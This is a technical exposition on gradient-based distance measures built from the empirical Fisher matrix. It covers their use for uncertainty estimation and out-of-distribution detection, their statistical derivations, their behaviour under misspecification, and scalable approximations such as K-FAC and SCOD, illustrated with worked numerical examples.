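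*An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2024) describes a related effect in optimisation. When an optimiser multiplies its step by the inverse of the empirical Fisher, the step's projection onto each training gradient is inversely proportional to that gradient's length. Examples with short gradients, which the model typically fits well already, therefore get the largest projections. The paper treats this as a defect to correct, and notes that the empirical Fisher of an over-parameterised model cannot be inverted without damping.

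Damping replaces F with F + λI, where λ is a small positive number. With λ = 1, the distances of the three gradients above become about 0.67, 1.67 and 1.67, so the short one is now closest. If λ is much larger than every eigenvalue of F, the distance is approximately ‖g‖²/λ, which ranks queries by the length of their gradients. Increasing λ from near zero therefore moves the distance from one that is equal for all training examples towards one that depends on the units of the parameters.

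A new input's gradient can have a component in a direction where every training gradient has none. Suppose the line in the four-point example gains a third parameter c, so that f = a + bt + cs, where s is a new feature. If s was 0 in every training example, F is diag(1, 4, 0). The table compares a query with nonzero s to one with an extreme value of t.

| Treatment of F | Query t = 0, s = 1 | Query t = 10, s = 0 |
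|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-inverse | 1 | 26 |
| Exact inverse, as a limit | infinite | 26 |
| Damping with λ = 0.01 | 101 | 25.9 |
| Damping with λ = 1 | 1.5 | 20.5 |

With the pseudo-inverse, the new feature contributes zero to the distance, so this query looks as typical as one in the middle of the training data. That is wrong if the goal is to detect unfamiliar inputs. With the exact inverse, the contribution is infinite, which is reasonable because the data contain no information about c. But when parameters far outnumber examples, almost any new gradient has some component outside the training directions, so almost every query would be infinitely far away.

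With damping, the feature contributes 1/λ, so the query with the new feature is farther away than the other if λ is below 4/99 ≈ 0.04, and closer if λ is above it. The training gradients can't be used to choose λ here, because the choice amounts to assuming how much c could matter. Schmitt and colleagues describe the empirical Fisher as easy to invert with "minuscule regularization", which is true numerically, but a minuscule λ also gives unseen directions an enormous weight. For their weather forecasts, which use only the diagonal of F, they used separate data to choose λ from powers of ten between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁹.

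F can be singular because of how the model is parameterized, even if the training data lacked nothing. In the model f(x) = uvx, doubling u and halving v leaves every prediction the same. The prediction gradient is (vx, ux), which has no component along the direction (u, −v) for any input x. F is therefore singular in that direction, but the pseudo-inverse loses nothing by ignoring it, since no query has a gradient there. Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameters always give different distributions, and this model is not. Bergamin and colleagues note that the true Fisher is invertible only for identifiable models, and that deep generative models typically aren't identifiable. They replace the Fisher with either the identity matrix or a diagonal matrix estimated from the training data.

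A query's gradient can have a component along an unseen direction but not along a redundant one. One can check for such a component by splitting the query's gradient g into FF⁺g, the part in the training directions, and the remainder g − FF⁺g. The distance computed from the first part, together with the length of the second, gives more information than a single damped distance, though the length again depends on the parameters' units.

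In practice the boundary between seen and unseen directions is rarely sharp. If v_i are the eigenvectors of F, scaled to length 1, and λ_i the corresponding eigenvalues, the damped distance is

gᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹g = Σ_i (v_iᵀg)² / (λ_i + λ)

Without damping, a direction with an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁸ has a hundred million times the weight of one with an eigenvalue of 1. Soen and Sun summarise earlier theory showing that in networks with random weights, most eigenvalues of the true Fisher are close to zero and the others are large. Those results don't show what the spectrum looks like after training. If it were similar, the choice of damping λ would matter even if no eigenvalue were exactly zero, because λ determines how much the many directions with small eigenvalues count.

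### The shape of the gradient cloud

Schmitt and colleagues explain the Mahalanobis distance as fitting a multivariate Gaussian to the data and computing the likelihood of a new point. If the data are Gaussian, points at the same distance are equally probable, and the distance has a known distribution. The formula needs only a mean and a covariance matrix, so some of its properties hold whatever the shape of the data's distribution.

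The average distance of the training examples equals the rank of F, so at most 1/k of them can have a distance greater than k times the rank. This bound is weak. With two parameters, up to 10 percent of the training gradients could have a distance above 20, whereas in a large Gaussian sample about 0.005 percent would. Thresholds taken from the Gaussian distribution can therefore cause far more false alarms than intended.

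Heavy tails also distort F. For example, a one-parameter model might have 1,000 training gradients, 998 of size 1 and two of size 100, with half of them positive and half negative. The two large gradients raise F from 1 to about 21, which lowers the distance of a query gradient of size 5 from 25 to about 1.2, so a clearly unusual query looks almost average.

Confident classifiers tend to produce such clouds. In the earlier case with p = 0.99 and one contrary label among 100 examples, the contrary example accounts for 99 percent of the total weight in F. Mislabelled or ambiguous examples can therefore largely determine which gradients count as typical. The true Fisher gives all 100 examples the same weight, which is another reason to prefer it for classifiers.

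Training gradients that form clusters, for instance one per class, cause a different error. Suppose they form two equal clusters centred on (10, 0) and (−10, 0), each with a variance of 1 in both directions. Then F is diag(101, 1).

| Query gradient | gᵀF⁻¹g | Squared distance to the nearest cluster, in its own spread |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 0.25 | 25 |
| (10, 3) | 10 | 9 |

The gradient (5, 0) lies in the empty space between the clusters, five standard deviations from the nearer centre, but its gradient distance is well below the training average of 2. An alternative could be to compute a separate mean for each class and use the distance to the nearest mean. This works for loss gradients, whose classes are known in training. It is harder to justify for a prediction gradient, because the residuals determine where along a line the training gradients lie, and a prediction gradient has no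 residual.

The low value for (5, 0) is reasonable as a measure of uncertainty, and is a mistake only if the distance is supposed to measure membership in the cloud. A parameter change along the first axis affects this query half as much as it affects a typical training example, so if the data constrain that direction well, they also constrain the query. Clusters are therefore a bigger problem for a user who wants to know whether the model has seen similar inputs than for one who wants to know how well the data determine a prediction.

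Bergamin and colleagues set a threshold without assuming that the cloud of gradients has any particular shape. They compute the distance for held-out examples and convert a query's distance into a p-value, the share of held-out distances that are at least as large. Flagging queries with a p-value below 0.01 then raises a false alarm on about 1 percent of ordinary inputs, even if the cloud has heavy tails or clusters. The procedure controls the false alarm rate but does not change the ranking of inputs by distance, so a query in the gap between two clusters still passes as ordinary.

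The distance can miss unusual inputs even when the gradients are perfectly Gaussian. Bergamin and colleagues consider data from a standard Gaussian in D dimensions and a model that has learned its mean correctly. The loss gradient of an input x is x, the Fisher matrix is the identity, and the distance is ‖x‖². With D = 1,000, ordinary inputs have distances of about 1,000, give or take 45. An input of all zeros has a distance of 0, so it looks as typical as possible, although the true distribution would almost never produce anything like it. They therefore combine the distance with a test of whether the input's log-likelihood is close to its usual value. Here the test statistic is |‖x‖² − D|/2, which is 500 for the input of all zeros and seldom above 50 for ordinary inputs.

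## Other derivations of the same formula

The gradient distance has the form gᵀΣg, where g is the query's prediction gradient and Σ is a positive definite matrix. Schmitt and colleagues call formulas of this form Delta Variances. Such formulas can be derived in several ways without using a cloud of gradients, with Σ set to F⁻¹/N, H⁻¹/N or H⁻¹FH⁻¹/N. The factor 1/N turns a distance into a variance without changing the ranking of queries, but the choice of matrix can reverse the ranking.

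### From uncertain parameters to uncertain predictions

A Bayesian describes the parameters with a posterior distribution. Different parameters give different predictions, and the delta method estimates how much the predictions vary. It replaces the quantity of interest u with a linear approximation around the trained parameters θ̄:

u_θ(z) ≈ u_θ̄(z) + gᵀ(θ − θ̄)

If the posterior has covariance Σ, the right-hand side has variance gᵀΣg. Schmitt and colleagues prove that for a Gaussian posterior whose covariance shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the error of this estimate is of order N^(−1.5). The variance is of order 1/N, so the relative error goes to zero as the amount of data grows.

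Their survival example shows how much data the delta method can need to be accurate. Suppose the model has one parameter θ, the chance of surviving a year, and 90 of 100 patients survived. With a prior that adds no information, the posterior standard deviation of θ is about 0.03. The chance of surviving ten years is θ¹⁰, whose gradient at θ = 0.9 is 3.87. The delta method therefore gives a standard deviation of 0.116 for the ten-year chance, and the exact posterior gives 0.114. If 9 of 10 patients survived, the delta method gives 0.37 and the exact posterior gives 0.29.

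The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives one choice of Σ, the inverse of the true Fisher, divided by N. The theorem assumes that the data come from the model at some parameter value θ₀, that the model is smooth and identifiable, and that the prior doesn't rule out values near θ₀. As N grows with the number of parameters fixed, the posterior approaches a Gaussian with this covariance, centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate. The empirical Fisher F converges to the true Fisher under the same conditions, so gᵀF⁻¹g/N estimates the epistemic variance of the prediction.

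In the four-point example, the distance of 26 at t = 10 corresponds to a variance of 6.5. This variance is exact under a flat prior, because the model is linear and the noise is Gaussian with a known variance. A new observation at t = 10 would have a variance of 7.5, since the noise adds 1.

Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions, identifiability among them, typically do not apply to neural networks.

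The Laplace approximation derives a Gaussian posterior without a limit theorem, by expanding the logarithm of the posterior to second order around its peak. The Gaussian has covariance H⁻¹/N. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, used a Gaussian approximation of this kind to put error bars on a network's parameters and outputs. A network's posterior usually has many peaks, and the approximation describes only one of them.

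In this derivation, damping also corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the parameters. A weight decay term of (α/2)‖θ‖² in the average loss gives each parameter a prior variance of 1/(Nα), and the posterior covariance becomes (H + αI)⁻¹/N. If a feature was zero in every training example, the posterior variance of its parameter equals the prior variance.

### Removing and adding training examples

One can also ask how much a prediction would change if the training data were a little different, which requires no probability distribution over parameters. Let g_i be the loss gradient of training example i, meaning the gradient of its log-likelihood, which points towards a better fit to that example. Lowering the example's weight in the loss from 1/N to (1 − ε)/N moves the optimum by about −(ε/N)H⁻¹g_i, so the example fits less well than before. Setting ε = 1 removes the example, so the query's value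 changes by about

−gᵀH⁻¹g_i / N

Schmitt and colleagues define the leave-one-out variance as N times the variance of the query's value over the N possible removals. The approximate changes average to zero because the training gradients do, which leaves

N · (1/N) Σ_i (gᵀH⁻¹g_i / N)² = gᵀH⁻¹FH⁻¹g / N

Statisticians call H⁻¹FH⁻¹ the sandwich because F is between two copies of H⁻¹. The approximation has been known since 1972 as the infinitesimal jackknife.

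Bootstrapping leads to the same matrix. It retrains the model on many random versions of the dataset and takes the variance of the predictions. Schmitt and colleagues analyse a version in which each model trains on a random half of the data, so every example has a relative weight of 0 or 2. They then shrink this perturbation, so that the weights are 1 − ε or 1 + ε. To first order, the effects of the individual examples add up, and the sandwich formula again gives the variance.

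These derivations assume a local optimum, an invertible Hessian and bounded second derivatives. They don't require the model to be correct or the optimum to be unique. But they hold for small changes in an example's weight, and removing an example may not be a small change. Deleting (2, 3) from the four points and refitting the line lowers the prediction at t = 10 from 10 to 7, but the formula gives 8.5. In linear regression, the exact change is 1/(1 − h) times the approximate one, where h is the example's leverage. Here h = 0.5 for every point, so each exact change is twice the approximate one, and the exact leave-one-out variance at t = 10 is 26, four times the sandwich estimate of 6.5.

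With thousands of examples and two parameters, the leverages would mostly be close to zero and the error negligible. In a network with more parameters than examples, the leverages can be close to 1. In the extreme case of a line fitted to two points, both residuals are zero, so reweighting the points doesn't change the line and the sandwich estimator gives a variance of zero, even though deleting either point would leave the line undetermined.

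Schmitt and colleagues also consider adding an example. An adversary places it at the query itself, with a label that differs from the current prediction by δ, a squared loss and a weight of ε/N. The same expansion shows that the prediction moves by about

εδ · gᵀH⁻¹g / N

This is the Laplace variance times εδ. Intuitively, it is linked to epistemic uncertainty because a prediction that one bad label can easily change is poorly supported by the existing data.

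Only the label in this attack is worst-case, because the location is fixed at the query. In the four-point example, a bad label at t = 10 would move the prediction at t = 2 three times as far as an equally bad label at t = 2. The formula is also accurate only when the weight is small. At full weight and with δ = 1, it gives a shift of 6.5 in the prediction at t = 10, but a refitted line cannot overshoot the new label and actually moves by 0.87.

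Schmitt and colleagues arrange the three matrices by interpretation:

| Σ times N | Bayesian reading | Frequentist reading |
|---|---|---|
| F⁻¹ | Bernstein–von Mises posterior | Distance from the training gradients |
| H⁻¹ | Laplace approximation | Effect of one injected example |
| H⁻¹FH⁻¹ | Posterior of a misspecified model | Leave-one-out and bootstrap variance |

The Bayesian reading in the last row appears to be a mistake. Schmitt and colleagues attribute it to *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012). A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the distribution of the data. The paper proves that the posterior of such a model has covariance approximately H⁻¹/N, given enough data and a single best parameter value. Kleijn and van der Vaart point out that this differs from the sandwich, which describes how the maximum-likelihood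 estimate would vary across repeated datasets.

### The score test and the Fisher kernel

The formula has been a test statistic since 1948, when C. R. Rao proposed the score test. The null hypothesis is that some new observations come from the model with parameters θ₀. If ℓ(θ) is the log-likelihood of these observations, the statistic is

S = ∇ℓ(θ₀)ᵀ I(θ₀)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ₀)

where I(θ₀) is the true Fisher of one observation multiplied by the number of observations. For a single query to a generative model, S is the gradient distance with the true Fisher in place of F. Under the null hypothesis the gradient is zero on average, and a large gradient is a sign that other parameters would suit the new data better.

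Bergamin and colleagues compare the score test with three related tests, the likelihood ratio, Wald and gradient tests, all of which require refitting the model to the new data. They tried to approximate two of these with a few optimisation steps, but the results were too unstable to use. The score test needs only a gradient at θ₀. When the log-likelihood is close to quadratic, S/2 approximates how much refitting would raise it. For example, for a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 and a new observation of 3, S is 9, and moving the mean to 3 raises the log-likelihood by 4.5.

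If the null hypothesis is true and the model has p parameters, S approximately follows a chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom. Its mean is p, which matches the average distance of the training examples when F is invertible. With two parameters, 5 percent of values under the null hypothesis would exceed 5.99, so the test provides a threshold without held-out data.

This requires an invertible information matrix, and θ₀ must be fixed in advance or estimated from far more data than is being tested. There must also be enough new observations for the sum of their gradients to be approximately Gaussian. A single query provides only one gradient, so the chi-square threshold is reliable only if individual gradients are already Gaussian. The held-out thresholds that Bergamin and colleagues use do not depend on this condition. The chi-square threshold also assumes a loss gradient. A prediction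 gradient lacks the residual, so there is no reason to expect its distance to follow a chi-square distribution.

A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two examples, and some classifiers, such as support vector machines, can work from these similarities alone. Jaakkola and Haussler (1998), in *Exploiting generative models in discriminative classifiers*, derived one from a generative model:

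K(x, x′) = g_xᵀ F_true⁻¹ g_x′

The Fisher kernel K(x, x′) is an inner product between the loss gradients of two inputs. The score statistic of a single input is K(x, x), the squared length of its gradient under this inner product. The squared distance between two inputs is K(x, x) − 2K(x, x′) + K(x′, x′).

One of Jaakkola and Haussler's experiments shows that gradients can contain information that the likelihood lacks. The task was to recognise splice sites, the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of a gene, among 9,350 DNA fragments of 25 letters each. They deliberately used the poorest possible generative model, which gives every sequence the same probability, so the likelihood cannot distinguish any two fragments. The fragments' gradients still differ, because the gradient with respect to the probabilities at each position depends on the letter there. A classifier built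 on these gradients outperformed two better generative models used on their own.

Jaakkola and Haussler consider the information matrix less important than the gradients and argue that it is immaterial asymptotically. For protein models with several thousand parameters, they used the plain inner product g_xᵀg_x′. That may be reasonable for a classifier, which can learn the weight of each direction from labels. But a distance is computed without labels, so omitting the matrix makes it depend on the units of the parameters.

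### The influence of individual examples

Inserting FF⁻¹ into the gradient distance and writing out F as an average gives

gᵀF⁻¹g = gᵀF⁻¹ F F⁻¹g = (1/N) Σ_i (gᵀF⁻¹g_i)²

The leave-one-out argument gave an effect of about −gᵀH⁻¹g_i/N for removing example i. When F is close to H, each term in the sum is therefore about N² times the squared effect of removing one training example, and the gradient distance is about N² times the mean squared influence of the training examples on the query. The identity is exact for any invertible F, but interpreting it in terms of influence requires F and H to be similar.

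For the query at t = 10 in the four-point example, the values of gᵀF⁻¹g_i are −4, 4, 6 and −6, and their squares average 26. For the query at t = 2, the values are 0, 0, 2 and −2, so to first order the prediction there depends only on the two points at t = 2, not the two at t = −2.

A large distance can mean that a prediction depends on a few training examples. Suppose a model has a separate parameter for some feature, and k of its 1,000 training examples have this feature. Half of these k examples have a gradient of +1 for that parameter, half have −1, and all other examples have 0. The parameter's diagonal entry in F is then k/1,000, so a query whose gradient is 1 for this parameter and 0 for every other has a distance of 1,000/k.

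| Training examples with the feature | Distance | Effect of removing one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 |

The effects in the last column assume that H equals F. Fewer examples determine the parameter, so each has more influence on it.

But the mean of the squares doesn't show how they are distributed. At t = 10, the distance is large even though all four points contribute, with shares of 15, 15, 35 and 35 percent. The prediction there is sensitive because it extrapolates, so small shifts in the line change it a lot. Telling the two situations apart requires looking at the individual terms.

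Researchers compute those terms to trace a prediction back to the training data. An influence function estimates how the prediction would change if one training example had less weight, and sorting the examples by this estimate shows which ones the prediction depends on most. The gradient distance summarizes the whole list in one number. It takes much less computation when there are many queries, because F⁻¹ can be computed once and no query has to be compared with every training example.

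*Estimating Informativeness of Samples with Smooth Unique Information* (Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues, 2021) measures the squared change in the network's outputs when one training example is left out, averaged over many test inputs. The gradient distance instead fixes a query and averages over training examples. If w and w₋ᵢ are the parameters with and without training example i, the paper's measure is approximately proportional to (w − w₋ᵢ)ᵀF_true(w − w₋ᵢ). Harutyunyan and colleagues found that mislabelled examples tend to have high values.

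They also give reasons to be careful with influence functions in deep learning. The method assumes that training has converged, which it usually hasn't, and they cite earlier work that found it inaccurate for large networks. They instead used a linear approximation of the network around its initial weights, which accurately predicted the effect of removing an example when the network was pre-trained. Inaccurate influence estimates weaken the claim that a large gradient distance identifies a fragile prediction, although they don't make the distance itself wrong.

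### When the model is misspecified

F and H agree if the model is correct and the data are plentiful, so all three choices of Σ then give the same variance. The variances can differ when the model is wrong, as a simple example from Kleijn and van der Vaart shows. The model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and unknown mean, but the data have variance σ². Then H = 1 and F approaches σ². With 100 observations, the three choices give these estimates of the variance of the fitted mean:

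| Σ | Formula | σ² = 4 | σ² = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F⁻¹/N | 1/(100σ²) | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| H⁻¹/N | 1/100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| H⁻¹FH⁻¹/N | σ²/100 | 0.04 | 0.0025 |

The sandwich gives the actual sampling variance. The posterior variance leaves out the extra noise, so when σ² = 4, a 95 percent credible interval would contain the true mean only about 67 percent of the time. F⁻¹/N shrinks as the data become noisier, which makes the estimate look more certain when it is actually less certain. It shrinks because noisier data produce larger, more spread-out training gradients, which reduces every query's Mahalanobis distance from their centre.

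*W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators* (2023), which studies how to get frequentist error estimates from a posterior, likewise states that posterior covariances match the sampling covariance only if the likelihood is correct and the prior is weak. *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2026) warns that credible intervals can be miscalibrated for the same reason.

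One remedy is to compute influences from the posterior. Giordano (2023), in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, shows that an example's influence on a posterior expectation has the form of a posterior covariance, which can be estimated from a single set of posterior samples. In the linear approximation, with posterior covariance H⁻¹/N, the covariance between the query's value and the log-likelihood of example i is gᵀH⁻¹g_i/N. Summing the squares of these covariances over the training set gives the sandwich variance.

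In the Gaussian example, every query gets the same correction, so the ranking stays the same. This no longer holds if the noise differs between regions. In the earlier variant of the four-point example, the outcomes are −1.9 and −2.1 at t = −2, and 1 and 3 at t = 2, while the model assumes a noise variance of 1 everywhere. At each location, the fitted line passes through the average of the two outcomes. If the squared residuals reflect the real noise, the variance of the fitted value is 0.01/2 = 0.005 on the left and 1/2 = 0.5 on the right.

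| Estimated variance | t = −2 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| F⁻¹/N | 50 | 0.5 |
| H⁻¹/N | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H⁻¹FH⁻¹/N | 0.005 | 0.5 |

The sandwich gives the correct variance at both places. F⁻¹/N overstates the variance on the left by a factor of 10,000 and ranks the better-determined prediction as the more uncertain one. Schmitt and colleagues note that statisticians still disagree about the sandwich. It also corrects only the variance, so if the true relationship is a curve, it describes how the best straight line would vary between datasets but not how far that line is from the curve.

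Schmitt and colleagues propose falling back on the out-of-distribution reading of gᵀF⁻¹g when the Bayesian assumptions fail. In this example, the formula still gives a correct Mahalanobis distance from the training gradients, but its value at t = −2 is large even though the input is familiar. The mismatch between loss gradients and prediction gradients therefore undermines both the out-of-distribution reading and the Bayesian one.

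The fallback works better when the query's loss gradient is available, as in a generative model. In the four-point variant, an outcome of −1.9 at t = −2 and an outcome of 3 at t = 2 both have a loss-gradient distance of 2.

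## Computing the distance for large networks

For a network with a billion parameters, F has 10¹⁸ entries and would take up about 4 exabytes at 4 bytes per entry. Inverting it by standard methods would take about 10²⁷ operations, because the work grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

Since F is an average of N outer products of training gradients, one can store the N gradients instead of F. But for 50,000 examples and a billion parameters, these gradients still fill 200 terabytes. The damped distance is gᵀu, where u solves (F + λI)u = g. Solving this equation iteratively avoids storing the gradients, because each step needs only the product of F with a vector. According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), such iterative methods need a number of operations proportional to N times p, the number of parameters. This is practical for a few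 queries but not for a detector that checks every input, because each new g requires a new solution.

The approximations below do most of their computation once, in advance. The table assumes a network with a billion parameters in layers with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Every method also requires the query's gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass for a single output.

| Approximation | Numbers kept | Size | Extra multiplications per query | Information lost |
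|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | p | 4 GB | 10⁹ | All correlations between parameters |
| K-FAC | 2p | 8 GB | 8 × 10¹² | Correlations between layers, and some within each layer |
| EK-FAC | 3p | 12 GB | 8 × 10¹² | As K-FAC, but less within each layer |
| Random projection to k = 4,096 | k² | 67 MB | 4 × 10¹² | All but k random directions |
| Low rank, k = 7 | kp | 28 GB | 7 × 10⁹ | All but the k directions of widest spread |

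### Keeping only the diagonal

The diagonal approximation ignores every off-diagonal entry of F:

gᵀF⁻¹g ≈ Σ_i g_i² / (F_ii + λ)

F_ii is the mean square of the training gradients for parameter i. Without damping, the distance doesn't depend on the units of individual parameters, and its average over the training examples is still p.

The approximation fails when a change in one parameter can offset a change in another. Suppose the four training points from the earlier example move 10 units to the right, to t = 8 and t = 12, with their outcomes unchanged. The residuals stay the same, but F now has diagonal entries of 1 and 104 and off-diagonal entries of 10.

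| Query | Exact distance | Diagonal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 26 | 1 |
| t = 10 | 1 | 1.96 |
| t = 20 | 26 | 4.85 |

The diagonal approximation assigns its smallest distance to t = 0, which is far outside the data. Near t = 10, a higher intercept and a lower slope almost cancel, so the data determine their combination much better than either parameter alone. The prediction at t = 0 depends only on the intercept, which the data determine less well than that combination. Subtracting 10 from every input would make F diagonal again, but a deep network has no similarly simple fix.

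Grünefeld and colleagues cite theory that correlations between the parameters of different units become weak in wide networks. They also cite a measurement by Dauncey and colleagues in which diagonal entries were about five times as large as the others within a block. The smaller entries still matter because there are so many of them. If a matrix for 1,000 parameters has 1 on the diagonal and 0.2 everywhere else, the variance along the direction in which all parameters change equally is about 201. The diagonal approximation treats this variance as 1, so it overstates the distance of a gradient in that direction by a factor of about 200.

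Schmitt and colleagues also try a small correction to the diagonal matrix. They multiply each layer's contribution to the distance by a factor learned from held-out data. This correction cannot restore correlations between parameters.

### Reusing the optimiser's statistics

The widely used optimiser Adam already tracks approximately the diagonal of F. For every parameter, it keeps a moving average v_i of the squared gradient and uses it to scale the training steps. Schmitt and colleagues propose reusing these averages after training. They compute the prediction gradient g, sum g_i²/(v_i + ε) over all parameters, where ε is the damping, and divide by N to estimate the variance. This requires no change to the training loop.

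But Adam squares the gradient of a whole minibatch, while F averages the squares of individual gradients. If a batch contains B independently drawn examples and the loss is their average, the expected value of v_i is

μ_i² + C_ii/B

where μ_i is the mean gradient for parameter i and C_ii its variance. The corresponding entry of F is μ_i² + C_ii. At an optimum μ_i is zero, so v_i is F_ii/B and the ranking of queries is unaffected. The scale does change. The recipe of Schmitt and colleagues sums the loss over the batch instead of averaging it, which makes v_i about B times F_ii. With batches of 32, the estimated variance is therefore about 32 times too small.

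Away from an optimum, the ranking can change too. For example, if two parameters' gradients both have variance 1, but one has a mean of 0.1 and the other a mean of zero, their entries in F are almost equal, at 1.01 and 1. With the loss averaged over batches of 1,000, their entries in v are 0.011 and 0.001, so the first parameter counts one-eleventh as much as the second.

The moving average also covers only recent steps, each with slightly different parameters. With a common decay of 0.001 per step, the window is about 1,000 steps long. Schmitt and colleagues used this decay with batches of 32 in their weather experiments, so their window covered about 32,000 examples, roughly matching the 50,000 in the training set. For a model trained on far more data, the window would cover only a small part of that data and might exclude examples that matter for a query.

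### Kronecker-factored blocks

K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, keeps some correlations within each layer. Suppose a layer multiplies its input vector a by a weight matrix W, and δ is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to W is the outer product δaᵀ, so each weight's entry is one number from δ times one from a. K-FAC assumes that the inputs and the output gradients vary independently:

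F_layer ≈ A ⊗ S, where A = average of aaᵀ and S = average of δδᵀ

The Kronecker product A ⊗ S contains every entry of A multiplied by every entry of S. Its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so one only has to invert A and S. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the exact block has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while A and S together have 34 million.

If the layer processes a single vector per query, its contribution to the distance is

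gᵀ(A ⊗ S)⁻¹g = (aᵀA⁻¹a)(δᵀS⁻¹δ)

Here a and δ belong to the query, and δ is the derivative of the prediction. For each layer, the formula multiplies a distance for the layer's input by a distance for the output's sensitivity to that layer, then sums these products over all layers. In a language model, the gradient is a sum of outer products over many tokens, so this shortcut does not apply and the computation per query rises to the figure in the table.

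The independence assumption can distort the distance considerably. Suppose a layer has a single weight, half of the examples have a = 1 and δ = ±10, and the other half have a = 10 and δ = ±1. Every gradient is 10 or −10, so the true Fisher entry is 100. K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of δ², which gives 50.5 × 50.5 ≈ 2,550 and makes squared distances about 25 times too small.

The eigenvalue-corrected form, EK-FAC, keeps the eigenvectors of A and S but measures the spread along them directly. If v_j are the eigenvectors of A and u_i those of S, it computes

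Λ_ij = average over the training examples of (u_iᵀδ)²(aᵀv_j)²

and, for a query whose gradient forms the matrix V,

distance = Σ_ij (u_iᵀVv_j)² / (Λ_ij + λ)

This is a diagonal approximation in rotated coordinates. In the example with one weight, it gives exactly 100. It still discards correlations between layers and between different pairs of eigenvectors.

On language models, these methods have mostly been used to compute influence functions, which need the same kind of inverse. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models generalise grammar, approximates the inverse Hessian with damped EK-FAC. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) does the same after replacing the Hessian with a Gauss–Newton matrix to avoid negative eigenvalues.

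### Random projection

Instead of simplifying F, one can shorten the gradients. Multiplying each gradient by a random matrix R with k rows and p columns gives a vector of length k. The matrix of these short vectors is RFRᵀ, which for k in the thousands is small enough to invert exactly:

distance = (Rg)ᵀ(RFRᵀ + λI)⁻¹(Rg)

R needs no storage because a computer can regenerate it from a random seed. A structured R based on a fast Fourier transform reduces the number of multiplications from kp to roughly p log p.

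Random projection approximately preserves inner products. If R is scaled to preserve squared lengths on average, the error in the inner product of two perpendicular gradients is typically 1/√k times the product of their lengths, or 1.6 percent for k = 4,096. The damped distance depends on the gradients only through their inner products, so projection changes it little if λ is large enough. If λ is small, errors in the inner products can change the distance substantially.

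Without damping, the projected distance cannot exceed the exact one. The exact distance is a maximum over all directions in which the parameters can move, while the projected distance considers only k random directions and their combinations, so it may miss the change that would affect the query most. If a query gradient points in a direction in which no training gradient has a component, its exact distance is infinite, but its projected distance is finite whenever RFRᵀ is invertible.

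This loss can also be useful. In a network with more parameters than examples, the undamped distance is usually N − 1 for every training example. If k is smaller than N, the projected distances can differ between examples, although their average is k when the projected matrix is invertible.

### SCOD and low-rank sketches

Low-rank methods keep the directions in which the training gradients spread most. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) introduces one such method, SCOD. It measures how much the model's output distribution for a query would change if the parameters varied as much as the training data allow.

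For a small parameter change Δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new output distributions is proportional to ΔᵀF_queryΔ, where F_query is the true Fisher of the query alone. If Δ comes from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, averaging gives the score

Unc = E[ΔᵀF_queryΔ] = Tr(F_query Σ)

Sharma and colleagues take Σ from a Laplace approximation with the true Fisher of the training set and a prior variance of ε² for each parameter:

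Σ = ½ (N F_true + I/(2ε²))⁻¹

The standard Laplace covariance is (N F_true + I/ε²)⁻¹. Theirs equals (2N F_true + I/ε²)⁻¹, so it effectively counts every training example twice.

Both matrices in the score have p rows and columns, but one can write them in smaller pieces. F_query equals LLᵀ, where L has one column for each of the network's d outputs. For a regression with one output and noise variance 1, L is simply the prediction gradient. The training matrix has eigenvalues λ_j and eigenvectors u_j, and at most Nd of the eigenvalues are not zero. The Woodbury identity, a formula for inverting a simple matrix plus a low-rank one, then gives

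Σ = ε² [ I − Σ_j (λ_j / (λ_j + c)) u_j u_jᵀ ], where c = 1/(2Nε²)

(The Σ with an index j is a sum.) Inserting this into the trace gives the two-term formula

Unc = ε²‖L‖² − ε² Σ_j (λ_j / (λ_j + c)) ‖Lᵀu_j‖²

where ‖L‖² is the sum of the squared entries of L. The first term is the uncertainty under the prior alone, and the second subtracts the part that the training data have removed. For a single output with noise variance 1, the result equals gᵀ(F_true + cI)⁻¹g/(2N), so SCOD computes a damped gradient distance with the true Fisher in place of F.

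The formula makes it easy to keep only the k largest eigenvalues. Omitting the other terms can only raise the score, because each would have been subtracted. In effect, SCOD treats the training data as containing no information about the omitted directions. Sharma and colleagues consider overestimating uncertainty safer than underestimating it. The error is small if the omitted eigenvalues are well below c.

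The three-parameter line from earlier, with F_true = diag(1, 4, 0), shows what happens when they are not. The table gives damped distances with c = 0.01 and omits the factor 1/(2N).

| Query | All eigenvalues | Only the largest |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0, s = 0 | 0.99 | 100 |
| t = 10, s = 0 | 25.9 | 125 |
| t = 0, s = 1 | 101 | 200 |

All the distances rise, but by very different factors. The query at t = 10 was 26 times as far away as the one in the middle of the data, and now the two distances are almost equal. Overestimation can therefore hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

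When the k eigenvalues that SCOD keeps are all much larger than c, the factors λ_j/(λ_j + c) are close to 1, and the score is approximately ε² times the squared length of the part of the gradient outside the top k directions. The score therefore barely reflects how far the query's gradient extends along those k directions, and it depends on the units of the parameters.

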